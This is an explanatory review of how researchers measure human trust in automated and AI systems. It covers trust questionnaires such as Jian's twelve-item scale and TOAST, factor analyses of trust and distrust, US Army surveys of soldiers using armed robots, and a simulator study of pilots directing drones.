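# Measuring trust in AI systems: why it is hard and what evidence different people need

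## What trust means and why it is hard to measure

Research on trust in AI grew out of older work on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Researchers study how willing people are to depend on a system that can fail, and whether the system deserves that trust. Armed forces, hospitals and transport regulators care about both questions because they have to decide whether to buy, approve or use such systems before anyone fully knows how they behave.

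Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to help people judge how far to trust a machine, describes an unmanned vehicle that carries a valuable load through a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. Sensors along the roads detect the pursuer only occasionally, so the vehicle's software has to choose routes with little information. An operator watching from a console can query the system, set it to drive more cautiously or aggressively, and approve or reject a plan, but does not know in detail how it picks a route.

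A real army would involve more people. A commander authorises the mission and answers for the result. Before the vehicle enters service, a developmental tester checks that it meets its specification, and an operational tester checks whether typical operators can complete missions with it in realistic conditions. A regulator may have to decide whether it can use public roads. All of these people, and those who live along the roads, are stakeholders, meaning that their decisions or their safety depend on the vehicle.

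### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In this field, trust usually means a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the system's failure would hurt them. This definition comes from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, and the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, adopted it in their report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust. In *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) point out that trustworthiness depends on the goals, the surroundings and the level of risk, so a vehicle can be trustworthy enough to carry rations but not to carry the wounded.

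Reliance is behavior, such as using a system, following its advice, or leaving it unchecked. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust is trust below it.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can change separately. Suppose mud blocks half the roadside sensors and no alarm sounds. The vehicle is now less trustworthy, but the operator trusts and uses it as before. Suppose instead that the operator hears of a crash involving the same model, which later turns out to have had nothing to do with the software. The operator trusts the vehicle less, although it is no worse, but keeps using it because the load must move and there is no other transport. Reliance can also change alone. If the commander gives the operator a second vehicle to watch, the operator may stop checking routes for lack of time, although neither the operator's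 opinion nor the machine has changed. Calibration is a relation between trust and trustworthiness, so it can't change unless at least one of them does. It is lost when either changes without the other, and it survives if both fall together.

Studies have found gaps between trust and trustworthiness, and between trust and reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more accurate over time for one group of participants and less accurate for another. Their ratings of trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, showed no significant difference between the groups and no significant change over time. Trust may have changed too little for the experiment to detect, even as the automation's trustworthiness rose for one group and fell for the other. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight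 graduate students in computer science, who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent, and who distrusted AI but used it heavily because nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and the students reported their own reliance, but the interviews do show that more use need not mean more trust.

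Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Counting how often people follow advice does not measure this. Suppose the vehicle's software proposes ten routes, eight good and two bad. One operator accepts the eight good routes and rejects the two bad ones. Another accepts both bad routes and six good ones, and rejects the other two good ones. Both have a reliance rate of 80 percent, but the first made the right call ten times and the second only six. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, makes the general point that neither a trust score nor a rate of agreement shows whether people can tell good advice from bad.

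### Obstacles to measurement

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists call it a latent variable, which they must infer from its signs. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe the problem with inferring it from behaviour. An operator who accepts an automated vehicle's route may trust it, may be too busy to check it, or may have had too little training to know what to check. Researchers can only guess at the cause unless they have controlled for the others, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

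People also differ in their general propensity to trust machines, even before they use a particular one. Some hold what researchers call a perfect automation schema, which means they expect near-flawless performance and forgive few errors. The National Academies describe studies in which highly reliable automation failed and people's trust then split into two clusters. Their prior disposition to trust did not explain the split well. Average trust can mislead in such cases because it may fall between the clusters and describe almost nobody in the group.

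Trust also changes with experience. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports on 22 drivers who rated their trust before and after each of five drives with a partly automated system. Average trust rose gradually during the first four drives and fell a little in the breaks between them. During the fifth drive the system failed, and trust fell. Measurements taken after the fourth and fifth drives would therefore have shown different levels of trust in the same drivers, and both would have been correct. Trust does not always follow performance, however. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that people do not begin to trust a system whose performance is below some threshold, roughly 70 to 85 percent depending on the task. The same research suggests that trust, once formed, can persist despite clear evidence against it. In simulated emergencies, people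 followed robots out of buildings after watching those same robots make serious mistakes.

Researchers can track trust by asking people to rate it often during a task. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* collected thirty ratings, one every ten trials, as the automation's accuracy rose or fell in steps between 50 and 100 percent. Most real tasks do not allow such frequent questions, and asking only at the end is less reliable because people forget how they felt and let the outcome influence their answer.

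Task and risk matter as much as timing. If nothing is at stake, a person has no reason to trust or distrust anything, so experimenters have to create stakes with cash bonuses or simulated attacks on a convoy. A volunteer's trust in a simulated convoy may not closely resemble a soldier's in a real one. Scores from different settings are also hard to compare, even when the questions are identical. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) gave the same nine-item questionnaire to 711 people who had watched a video about police face recognition and 227 who had watched one about paying by face. They also asked everyone to pick a description of their trust, from "I trust it completely" down to complete distrust. For the police system, people who picked different descriptions had clearly different scores. For the payment system, the scores for several neighbouring descriptions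 were too similar to tell apart, and the researchers had to merge seven categories into four before the differences held in both groups. They treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust that calls for a closer look, rather than as the goal.

Trust also has parts, and a person can rate them differently. Razin and Alexander describe growing agreement on three. Competence is the expectation that the system can do the job. Integrity is the expectation that it will keep to laws, norms and values the person accepts. Goodwill, usually called benevolence in psychology, is the expectation that it supports the person's own goals. These categories fit people better than machines, because a vehicle has no intentions. Lee and See therefore translated them into performance (how well the automation works), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). An operator might rate the vehicle's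 competence highly while suspecting that its designers cared more about the load than about anyone standing in the road, and a single trust score would not show that difference.

Researchers also disagree about the components of trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists several recent questionnaires for chatbots and similar systems, whose components barely overlap. One has competence, benevolence and reciprocity. Another has eight components, including attachment, faith and institutional credibility. A third includes the suspension of critical judgment, which most designers of safety-critical systems would consider a fault in the user. Some researchers think distrust is a separate attitude rather than a low level of trust. If so, a single scale cannot measure both.

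Razin and Alexander count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature and more than sixty proposed measures. The second figure comes from *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), which found 62 distinct questionnaires across 173 experiments. In a third of the experiments, the researchers used a questionnaire they had made up themselves. Some definitions treat trust as an attitude and others as an intention to act, and many questionnaires mix items of both kinds. On a mixed questionnaire, two people who think equally well of a vehicle would get different scores if only one of them planned to use it.

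Last, asking about trust may change what the researcher wants to measure. Filling in a form interrupts the task, and psychologists have found in other fields that questions about a behaviour can change the behaviour. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) had 149 people classify abstract patterns with the help of an AI, and varied the timing and number of trust questions. Neither affected how often people followed the AI, though this was one experiment on a task with little to lose. Trust scores were only weakly related to reliance, which is a problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from questionnaires. People's reliance instead matched the accuracy they had been told to expect.

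### Three families of measure

Kohn and colleagues found thirty ways of measuring trust in automation and sorted them into three families. Self-report measures, such as questionnaires and single ratings, are inexpensive and address trust directly, but they depend on people's memory and self-knowledge. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they accept advice, double-check it or take back control. They need not interrupt the task, but workload and risk also affect them. Physiological measures include eye movements, heart rate, sweating and brain activity. They can follow a person from moment to moment, but most respond to any kind of stress or effort. Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart rate or sweating as a main measure until researchers have validated them better. They favour eye tracking more, reasoning that people watch a machine less when they trust it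 more. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) linked electrical brain activity and pupil size to how accurate a music recommender was and how much reward listeners expected from it, but these links are still some way from a working measure of trust.

The common advice to combine families of measures is good, but it does not solve the problem, because the families often disagree. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies in which self-reported trust and behaviour were closely related and others in which they diverged. When they diverge, researchers have no independent measure of trust to check either one against.

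Researchers can judge a measure of trust by its reliability and validity. A reliable measure is consistent, so it gives similar results in similar conditions, and questions about the same thing get similar answers. (Engineers also call a machine reliable when it keeps working, which causes some confusion.) A valid measure captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Ten reworded versions of "the vehicle is accurate" would draw very consistent answers, but they would measure a belief about accuracy, which is only part of trust.

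Cronbach's alpha, the most common statistic for consistency, is roughly the average of how closely people's scores on one half of the questions follow their scores on the other half, taken over every possible split. Razin and Feigh want a value above 0.7 for an experimental questionnaire, but treat one above 0.95 as a sign that the questions repeat each other. Validity takes more work to establish. Researchers look at whether the score agrees with other measures of trust, differs from measures of something else, and changes in situations where trust ought to change. Much of the field has skipped these checks. Of the 62 questionnaires, 24 percent came with no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24 percent came with alpha alone.

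### What different people need to know

Four more terms describe what people know about a system, and writers often confuse them. Transparency is how much a given person can see of the system's workings, state and limits. Explainability is how far someone can give reasons for a particular output, such as the vehicle's left turn at the last junction. Understandability is how easily a given person can make sense of what they are shown. A mental model is the picture of the system that a person forms and uses to predict what it will do next. Publishing the vehicle's source code would make it very transparent to a software engineer but no more understandable to the operator, whose mental model might not change.

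None of these guarantees trust. Razin and Alexander call it a widespread myth that people will trust AI more if it becomes more transparent. Openness about a bad system ought to lower trust, which makes that trust better calibrated. They also cite research in which the appearance of transparency reassured people whether or not the transparency was real. Too much information, they warn, can overload operators until they rely on the system because they cannot keep up.

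From this they draw their main claim for testers, which is that stakeholders need different kinds and amounts of evidence about the same system.

| Stakeholder | Decision | Proposed need |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental tester | Does the system meet its specification? | A different level of transparency about the algorithm from the one an operator or operational tester needs |
| Operational tester | Can typical users do the mission with it? | Tests with real operators, and enough time for their trust to form |
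| Operator | Use it or override it? | Understanding of what it is for and when it will work, more than of how it works |
| Commander | Authorise its use? | Confidence that it serves the mission without endangering allies or civilians |
| Regulator | Approve it? | Perhaps more explainability than the operator, and an assessment of threats such as deliberate attacks on the AI |
| Public | Accept it? | Evidence of fairness, and the design choices behind it |

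A good result for one person can be useless to another. In one example, a system performs a task with 93 percent accuracy, which could satisfy its developers, but it may still be unsuitable because the operator thinks it is performing a different task or needs it to perform a different one.

The claim is plausible, and others have made similar ones. Israelsen notes that doctors want to know why a model made a prediction because they are liable for the treatment, while governments want citizens to be able to understand why a lender refused them. The National Academies say that transparency can mean different things to different stakeholders, even within one organisation. But Razin and Alexander base their argument mostly on the jobs people do. They ran no experiment in which several groups judged the same system, and they say only that developmental testers need a different level of transparency,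 without saying how much is enough.

Real systems offer a harder test of the claim that different people need different evidence to trust the same system. If the claim is right, test results that satisfied an aircraft's engineers may not convince its pilots, and a regulator and a passenger will want different evidence about the same self-driving taxi. A single set of test results that satisfied everyone would count against the claim.

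## The standard trust questionnaire and the US Army's attempt at its own

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in machines is a list of twelve statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, had already described the method. The Air Force paid for the work.

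Earlier researchers had written their questions to fit their own theories of trust, which differed. Some had borrowed ideas from studies of romantic partners without checking whether trusting a machine means the same as trusting a person. Most had assumed that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues wanted to start instead from the words people connect with trust.

### From words to statements

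Seven graduate students of English and linguistics judged 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. They also wrote their own descriptions of trust, which supplied another 38 words. The researchers cut the list to 96 by removing words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous, such as "assertion", which some students linked with trust and others with its absence.

Next, 120 students rated how strongly each word related to trust or to distrust. Some were asked about trust in general, some about trust between people, and some about trust in automated systems. For automated systems, the words' average trust and distrust ratings had a correlation of −0.95, close to the minimum of −1, which would mean that one rating always fell as the other rose. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension, so a single questionnaire could cover both.

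That conclusion goes further than the data. The students rated words, and the correlation across those words shows that they treat "trust" and "distrust" as opposites in meaning. Someone who works with a particular machine might still trust it in one respect and distrust it in another, and only a correlation across users of a real system could rule that out.

For the last step, the researchers kept the 30 words with the strongest links to trust or distrust. Thirty students rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, including "love" and "sneaky", but only ten did so with automated systems in mind. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group the words rated most alike into twelve clusters, and wrote one statement for each.

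| No. | Statement | Some of the words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | cheat, lie, phony |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | steal, sneaky |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | suspicion, mistrust |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5 | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | harm, cruel |
| 6 | I am confident in the system | confidence, assurance |
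| 7 | The system provides security | security |
| 8 | The system has integrity | integrity, honor |
| 9 | The system is dependable | loyalty, fidelity |
| 10 | The system is reliable | reliability, friendship, love |
| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

Several of these would suit a business partner better than a radar. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* entry found that the questionnaire met six of their thirteen quality checks. Its creators never defined trust, never explained how they turned words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. The reviewers also noticed that the clusters of words seem to come from the ratings of trust between people. The diagrams in the 1998 report support this, because the clusters match the diagram labelled as trust between humans, not the one for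 machines. The two labels may be swapped, though, because the text pairs "fidelity" with "loyalty" for machines, and of these two diagrams only the one labelled for humans groups them together.

Jian and colleagues called their questionnaire a proposal and suggested testing it by changing a system's quality during a task and checking that people's reliance and ratings both changed accordingly. Other researchers mostly adopted it before it had been tested this way, and by 2024 it had more than 1,400 citations.

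### One attitude or two

People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements are negative. To get a single trust score, some researchers subtract each of those five ratings from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all twelve. Others score distrust and trust separately, averaging the first five ratings for distrust and the last seven for trust.

The choice matters for people with mixed opinions or none. Someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it on scientific references might answer 7 to every item, for a single score of 4.5. A newcomer with no reason yet to trust or distrust it might answer 1 to every item, for a score of 3.5. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, so they don't show that the first person knows the chatbot well and the second doesn't know it at all.

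Researchers use factor analysis to decide whether the answers reflect one attitude or two. It treats each answer as partly the result of a hidden attitude, called a factor, and partly the result of something peculiar to that statement. The strength of the link between a factor and a statement is the statement's loading. If a single factor lies behind all the statements, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. It follows that for statements 1, 2, 9 and 10,

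r(1,2) × r(9,10) = r(1,9) × r(2,10),

where r(1,2) is the correlation between statements 1 and 2, and so on. Both sides are the product of the same four loadings.

*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) reports the correlations needed to check this. It pools 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army experiments, in which participants and software looked for targets from a simulated vehicle. With the negative ratings reversed, "deceptive" and "underhanded" have a correlation of 0.76, and "dependable" and "reliable" have one of 0.90, so the left side is 0.76 × 0.90 = 0.68. "Deceptive" and "dependable" have a correlation of 0.50, and "underhanded" and "reliable" have one of 0.46, so the right side is only 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.23. One attitude can't produce both results, but two can if the negative statements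 load on one and the positive statements on the other. The two factors had a correlation of 0.56 in the Army data, so they are related but distinct.

Wright and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues, in which 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the questionnaire after each of three rounds. Two related factors also fitted these students' answers better than one. Perrig and colleagues found the same in 2023 with an AI that valued property, but the task was low-risk and the AI always behaved well.

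Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues later ran a much larger test, reported in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). They showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. The researchers measured how well one-factor and two-factor models reproduced the pattern in participants' questionnaire answers.

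| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error, with a penalty for complexity) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (average error in the correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement over assuming no correlations) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

Two factors clearly do better, although they still miss the first threshold. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, or about −0.77 after allowing for random error in both. That is much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found among words. Positive feelings also correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, those two correlations would be about the same size.

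The wording of the statements is another possible explanation, as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. Every distrust statement is negative and every trust statement is positive, and some people skim or misread negative statements. Software usability questionnaires have split into two factors for this reason alone. They respond that theories of trust give independent grounds for separating it from distrust, which is a reasonable argument but a theoretical one. A better test would be to add negative statements about trust, such as "I can't depend on the system", and see whether they group with the trust or the distrust statements.

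Wright and colleagues also applied the two scores to an earlier experiment, in which 20 people classified threats with the help of a software agent. The single score was significantly lower when people had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning themselves than when the agent supplied it. When trust and distrust were scored separately, the drop in trust just missed statistical significance, and distrust didn't change significantly. Twenty people are too few to show that separating the scores adds much. Still, researchers lose nothing by publishing both scores, even before they settle whether trust and distrust are distinct, because readers can always combine the two.

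### Bias, editing and a three-item version

The questionnaire's scores may also be too high. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the original wording skews ratings upward, and they counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. If they are right, a commander can't take an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that crews trust a system. Comparisons between two systems are safer, provided the bias affects both equally.

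Many other researchers do alter it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of validated questionnaires, often by replacing "the system" with the name of what is being studied. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo the original validation. Scharowski and colleagues had to change "system" to "AI" themselves, so strictly speaking they validated a slightly different questionnaire.

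McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested it on a wider range of AI. They asked 270 Americans to read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or an app for medical diagnosis. The AI performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. Another 270 people read stories in which the AI showed higher or lower integrity, with a flight-booking app in place of the medical one. Trust scores were much higher for the better AI in every comparison. The smallest gap was about one and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). Scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the AI's advice. However, the readers had nothing to lose by trusting the AI, and McGrath and colleagues accept that people don't always do what they say they will.

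The answers again fell into two factors, with a fit that McGrath and colleagues call "adequate to good". Both models they compared had two factors, so they did not test two factors against one. They still averaged all twelve statements into a single score, and defended it by citing the questionnaire's high internal consistency, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. But a high alpha doesn't show that there is only one factor, because two related factors can also produce it. The correlations that Wright and colleagues published also imply an alpha of about 0.94, even though those answers clearly divide in two.

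McGrath and colleagues also wanted a shorter version for researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly. Repeated questionnaires can produce unusable data. One of the Army experiments that Wright and colleagues pooled had a schedule of 22 questionnaires. Wright and colleagues discarded 95 of the 308 returned, because the answers were incomplete or careless or came from stand-ins for missing participants. The short version keeps only the statements about confidence, reliability and being able to trust the system, which is referred to as "the AI assistant". In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, it distinguished good assistants from bad ones much as the full version did, including when the assistants differed in integrity.

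The short version's alpha was 0.97, above the 0.95 that Razin and Feigh treat as a sign of repetition. All three statements also come from the positive group, so a low score could mean either active suspicion or just a lack of confidence. The short version is still useful for tracking changes in trust over a long task.

### TOAST, a questionnaire for military testers

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, developed a different questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), with military testing in mind. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists its nine statements, none of which describes the system as underhanded or as having integrity. In four of them, people rate how well they understand what the system should do, what it can do, what its limits are and how it carries out tasks. The other five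 concern performance. They cover whether the system helps people reach their goals, performs consistently and performs as it should, whether people feel comfortable relying on its information, and whether its responses rarely surprise them.

Its creators first tested it on one sample of people with military ties and one of civilians. In both, the answers fell into the two intended factors, and scores on each factor predicted people's scores for related attitudes.

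Ratings run from 1 to 7. Suppose one operator gives 7 to all four understanding statements and 3 to all five performance statements, for a total of 28 + 15 = 43. A second operator gives 3, 3, 3 and 4 for understanding and 6 to every performance statement, for a total of 13 + 30 = 43. A tester who saw only the totals would treat these operators alike. But the first thinks they know the system well and has a low opinion of it. If they are right, more training won't help, and the engineers need to fix the system. The second has a high opinion of a system they barely understand, and may rely on it in conditions it can't handle.

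The understanding score records only how well people think they understand the system, so an operator with a mistaken mental model can honestly give all four statements a 7. The performance statement about surprise is also ambiguous, because a person who knows exactly how a bad system fails may rarely be surprised by it.

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores match behaviour. They recruited 294 people online to sort bullets from empty casings, with the help of software called Helper that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. At first, participants could overrule Helper on each item. Later they had to decide in advance whether Helper would sort a whole block of four, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for mistakes. They filled in TOAST before training, after the single items and after the blocks.

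In the first stage, scores fell among people with the poor Helper and stayed level among people with the good one, as they should. After the blocks, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though the good Helper was as accurate as before. Porter and Fealing could not tell whether people lost trust because they had to commit to four items at once or because watching Helper work through the blocks changed their opinion of it.

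The result for behaviour was worse. People sorted more blocks by hand as the penalties rose, but TOAST scores had a correlation of only −0.03 with the measure of reliance. This unusual measure captured how sharply each person's choices changed as the penalty grew, not how often they used Helper overall. Two people could react equally strongly to the penalties even if one used Helper far more than the other. The result is a reason to be wary of predicting behaviour from TOAST scores, but it doesn't show whether people with higher scores use a system more.

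In the announcement of an April 2022 briefing, Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for evaluating the trust of "any human using any system", but an Army laboratory took the opposite view.

### The Army's own survey

In 2023 the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find ways of assuring that military AI deserves people's trust. (CaTE also produced a guidebook on evidence for decision-makers, discussed later.) The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site in New Jersey, was given the job of measuring trust in AI-enabled weapons.

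*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why the laboratory wanted new questions. In the team's view, the existing questionnaires, including Jian's and TOAST, are general and miss what is particular to trusting a weapon in battle. Most participants in their validation studies were civilians or young service members with little field experience. Combat is also more stressful than a laboratory task, and a mistake by an armed machine can kill the wrong person. These are good reasons to doubt the old questionnaires, but they don't show that the questionnaires fail. The team reported no comparison in which soldiers answered both kinds and the new questions did better.

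The team collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events that became steadily more realistic.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with the armed robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drones drop live munitions, handled the equipment and heard how it can fail |
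| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 worked with a four-legged robot that fired live rounds |

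The researchers built the virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the earlier tabletop exercise, and added errors that soldiers and machines had made in the field. They also lived alongside one unit for a month, with recorders on soldiers' packs and cameras on their uniforms.

To write the survey, they consulted an experienced major and a sergeant first class through the military academy at West Point. Soldiers had to say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy", the Army's term for a fellow soldier who looks out for you, and explain each answer. The questions covered actions that can get people killed, such as staying hidden, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Depending on the question, soldiers gave a rating from 1 to 5, chose true or false, or answered in their own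 words.

This comparison gives trust a concrete meaning, but it may not fit how soldiers think of the machines. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of surveys of more than 130 soldiers. Respondents expected armed robots to make units more lethal and reduce their workload, but did not see them as possible battle buddies or teammates. If soldiers think of an armed drone as equipment, they could trust it completely, as they might a rifle, and still not prefer it to a battle buddy. A low rating on that comparison would then be weak evidence of whether they would use the drone.

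The team ran a factor analysis on answers from the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment, and extracted four factors. The first concerned whether the device follows the mission plan and works properly, the second its negligence or danger, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth puzzled them, because it contained positive questions about trust that nevertheless had negative loadings. They concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust". They also blamed some confusing or double-barrelled questions. (A double-barrelled question combines two in one, so that a soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to "Is it accurate and safe?")

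Their doubts are justified. Positive questions about trust formed a separate factor from the questions about function, danger and comparison with a soldier, so adding everything into one score would mix trust with opinions about other things. The negative loadings are the weakest reason for doubt, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. If all its loadings are negative, an analyst can reverse them without changing the results.

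The sample was also small. The three events involved 67 soldiers, and the reviewers at the HRI Scale Database look for ten people per item, so the sample would be enough for a survey of six questions. The soldiers had also used different machines, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between a drone, a robot and planning software. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), the slides that presented the survey at a conference in March 2025, listed only the first two factors.

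At the live-fire event, equipment failures also made trust in the AI hard to measure. The researchers had divided the 18 drone operators into three groups, whose drones were meant to succeed at different rates, to see how trust changed with performance. The trial ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot malfunctioned too, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its aim and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on trust, and it surely affected what the soldiers thought. But it also spoiled the design, because a soldier who rates a drone lower after watching it break may be judging its motors rather than its AI. The team did not publish trust scores for the event.

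That distinction may not matter much to the soldiers. In the companion surveys, Mezzacappa and colleagues found that soldiers judge a weapon as a whole, including its battery life, weight and ability to survive bad weather. One of Mezzacappa's slides quotes a soldier's advice to engineers: "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". A questionnaire that isolates trust in the AI would help its developers find faults, but it could miss the reason a platoon doesn't use the drone.

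*Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) reports another attempt to fit questions to the task. It piloted questions for test engineers, written around particular situations such as receiving a suspicious email claiming to be from the company's IT staff. Scores were higher for the AI designed to be more responsive, and the added context made answers easier to interpret. However, some participants apparently copied and pasted their responses, so the pilot is a weak basis for judging the method.

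The Army's companion surveys revealed more about what soldiers want to know before they trust a weapon. Soldiers asked how it distinguishes friend from foe, how accurate it is, how often it has succeeded and failed on similar missions, and at what ranges it is safe and effective. Those who decide whether to use it wanted above all to try it themselves in varied, difficult conditions. After that, they most valued accounts from soldiers who had done so. They also needed results from tests in similar conditions, run by third parties with no stake in the outcome.

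## Fighter pilots directing drones: four measures of trust compared

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) compared a trust questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission with three measures taken during the mission. The participants flew a simulated F-16 fighter while directing four drones.

The US Air Force calls such drones collaborative combat aircraft and wants them to carry out broad orders on their own so that the pilot has less to do. A pilot who distrusts them may check everything they do and end up busier than before. One who trusts them too much may attack a decoy that the drones identify as a target.

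### The missions and the measures

Of the 28 participants, 14 were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 had little or no flying experience. Everyone flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences. In each mission the drones found five suspected sites, some of them decoys. Software combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each site, and a score above 80 percent amounted to advice to attack. Participants could check the score by opening each drone's own readings. After they attacked or dismissed a site, a message showed whether they had been right.

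The researchers varied the quality of the advice by making some scores misleading. In their account of the results, the advice was good throughout mission 2 and bad throughout mission 4. Mission 1 had three bad recommendations followed by two good ones, and mission 3 had three good ones followed by two bad ones. In missions 1 and 2, some fishing boats also turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which was meant to increase their workload.

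The published plan of the experiment doesn't match this. It lists mission 3 as having only bad recommendations, and mission 4 as having two good ones followed by three bad ones. The labels are probably swapped, because otherwise people gave high trust ratings in a mission where every recommendation was bad. Even if they are, it is unclear whether the mission that began well had two good recommendations or three.

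Participants gave continuous self-reports by rating their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet in the cockpit. They could do this at any time, and the rating button blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds. After each mission, they filled in a questionnaire about how dependable, predictable and consistent the drones had been. The researchers also recorded the percentage of recommendations that participants followed (compliance) and measured heart rate with a wristband.

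| Measure | Good advice compared with bad | Link with other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating during the mission | 3.82 against 2.37 | Correlation of 0.59 with the questionnaire; no significant link with compliance |
| Questionnaire after the mission | No comparison published | Correlation of 0.48 with compliance |
| Compliance | Significantly higher with good advice | See above |
| Heart rate | No comparison published | None published |

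The "good" average covers missions 2 and 3, and the "bad" average covers missions 1 and 4.

### How far the measures agreed

The gap between 3.82 and 2.37 is large and accounts for 46 percent of the variation in ratings. Trust should fall when advice gets worse, so this supports the rating as a measure of trust. However, these averages give extra weight to ratings that people entered close to a message saying whether they had been right, so they partly reflect how people react to being proved right or wrong. A pilot in a real war may not learn for days whether a destroyed site was a decoy.

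Scielzo and Lin also claim that the rating has convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Their evidence is its correlation of 0.59 with the questionnaire, which means that the two share about 35 percent of their variation.

The correlation of 0.59 between the ratings and the questionnaire is decent, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Both measures are self-reports by the same person about the same mission, so someone who gives generous marks will score high on both. Both probably also respond to the quality of the advice. Since advice quality accounts for 46 percent of the variation in ratings, its correlation with them is the square root of 0.46, or 0.68. If it is as closely related to the questionnaire, the two measures would correlate at 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46 even if they had nothing else in common. Most of the 0.59 could therefore come from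 people noticing bad advice. To find out whether the measures agree about who trusts the drones more, the researchers would have to calculate the correlation separately for each mission.

The researchers had also changed the questionnaire. Its positive items overlapped heavily, so they merged them into one score and left out the other items. The rating therefore agrees with an adapted questionnaire that nobody had validated separately.

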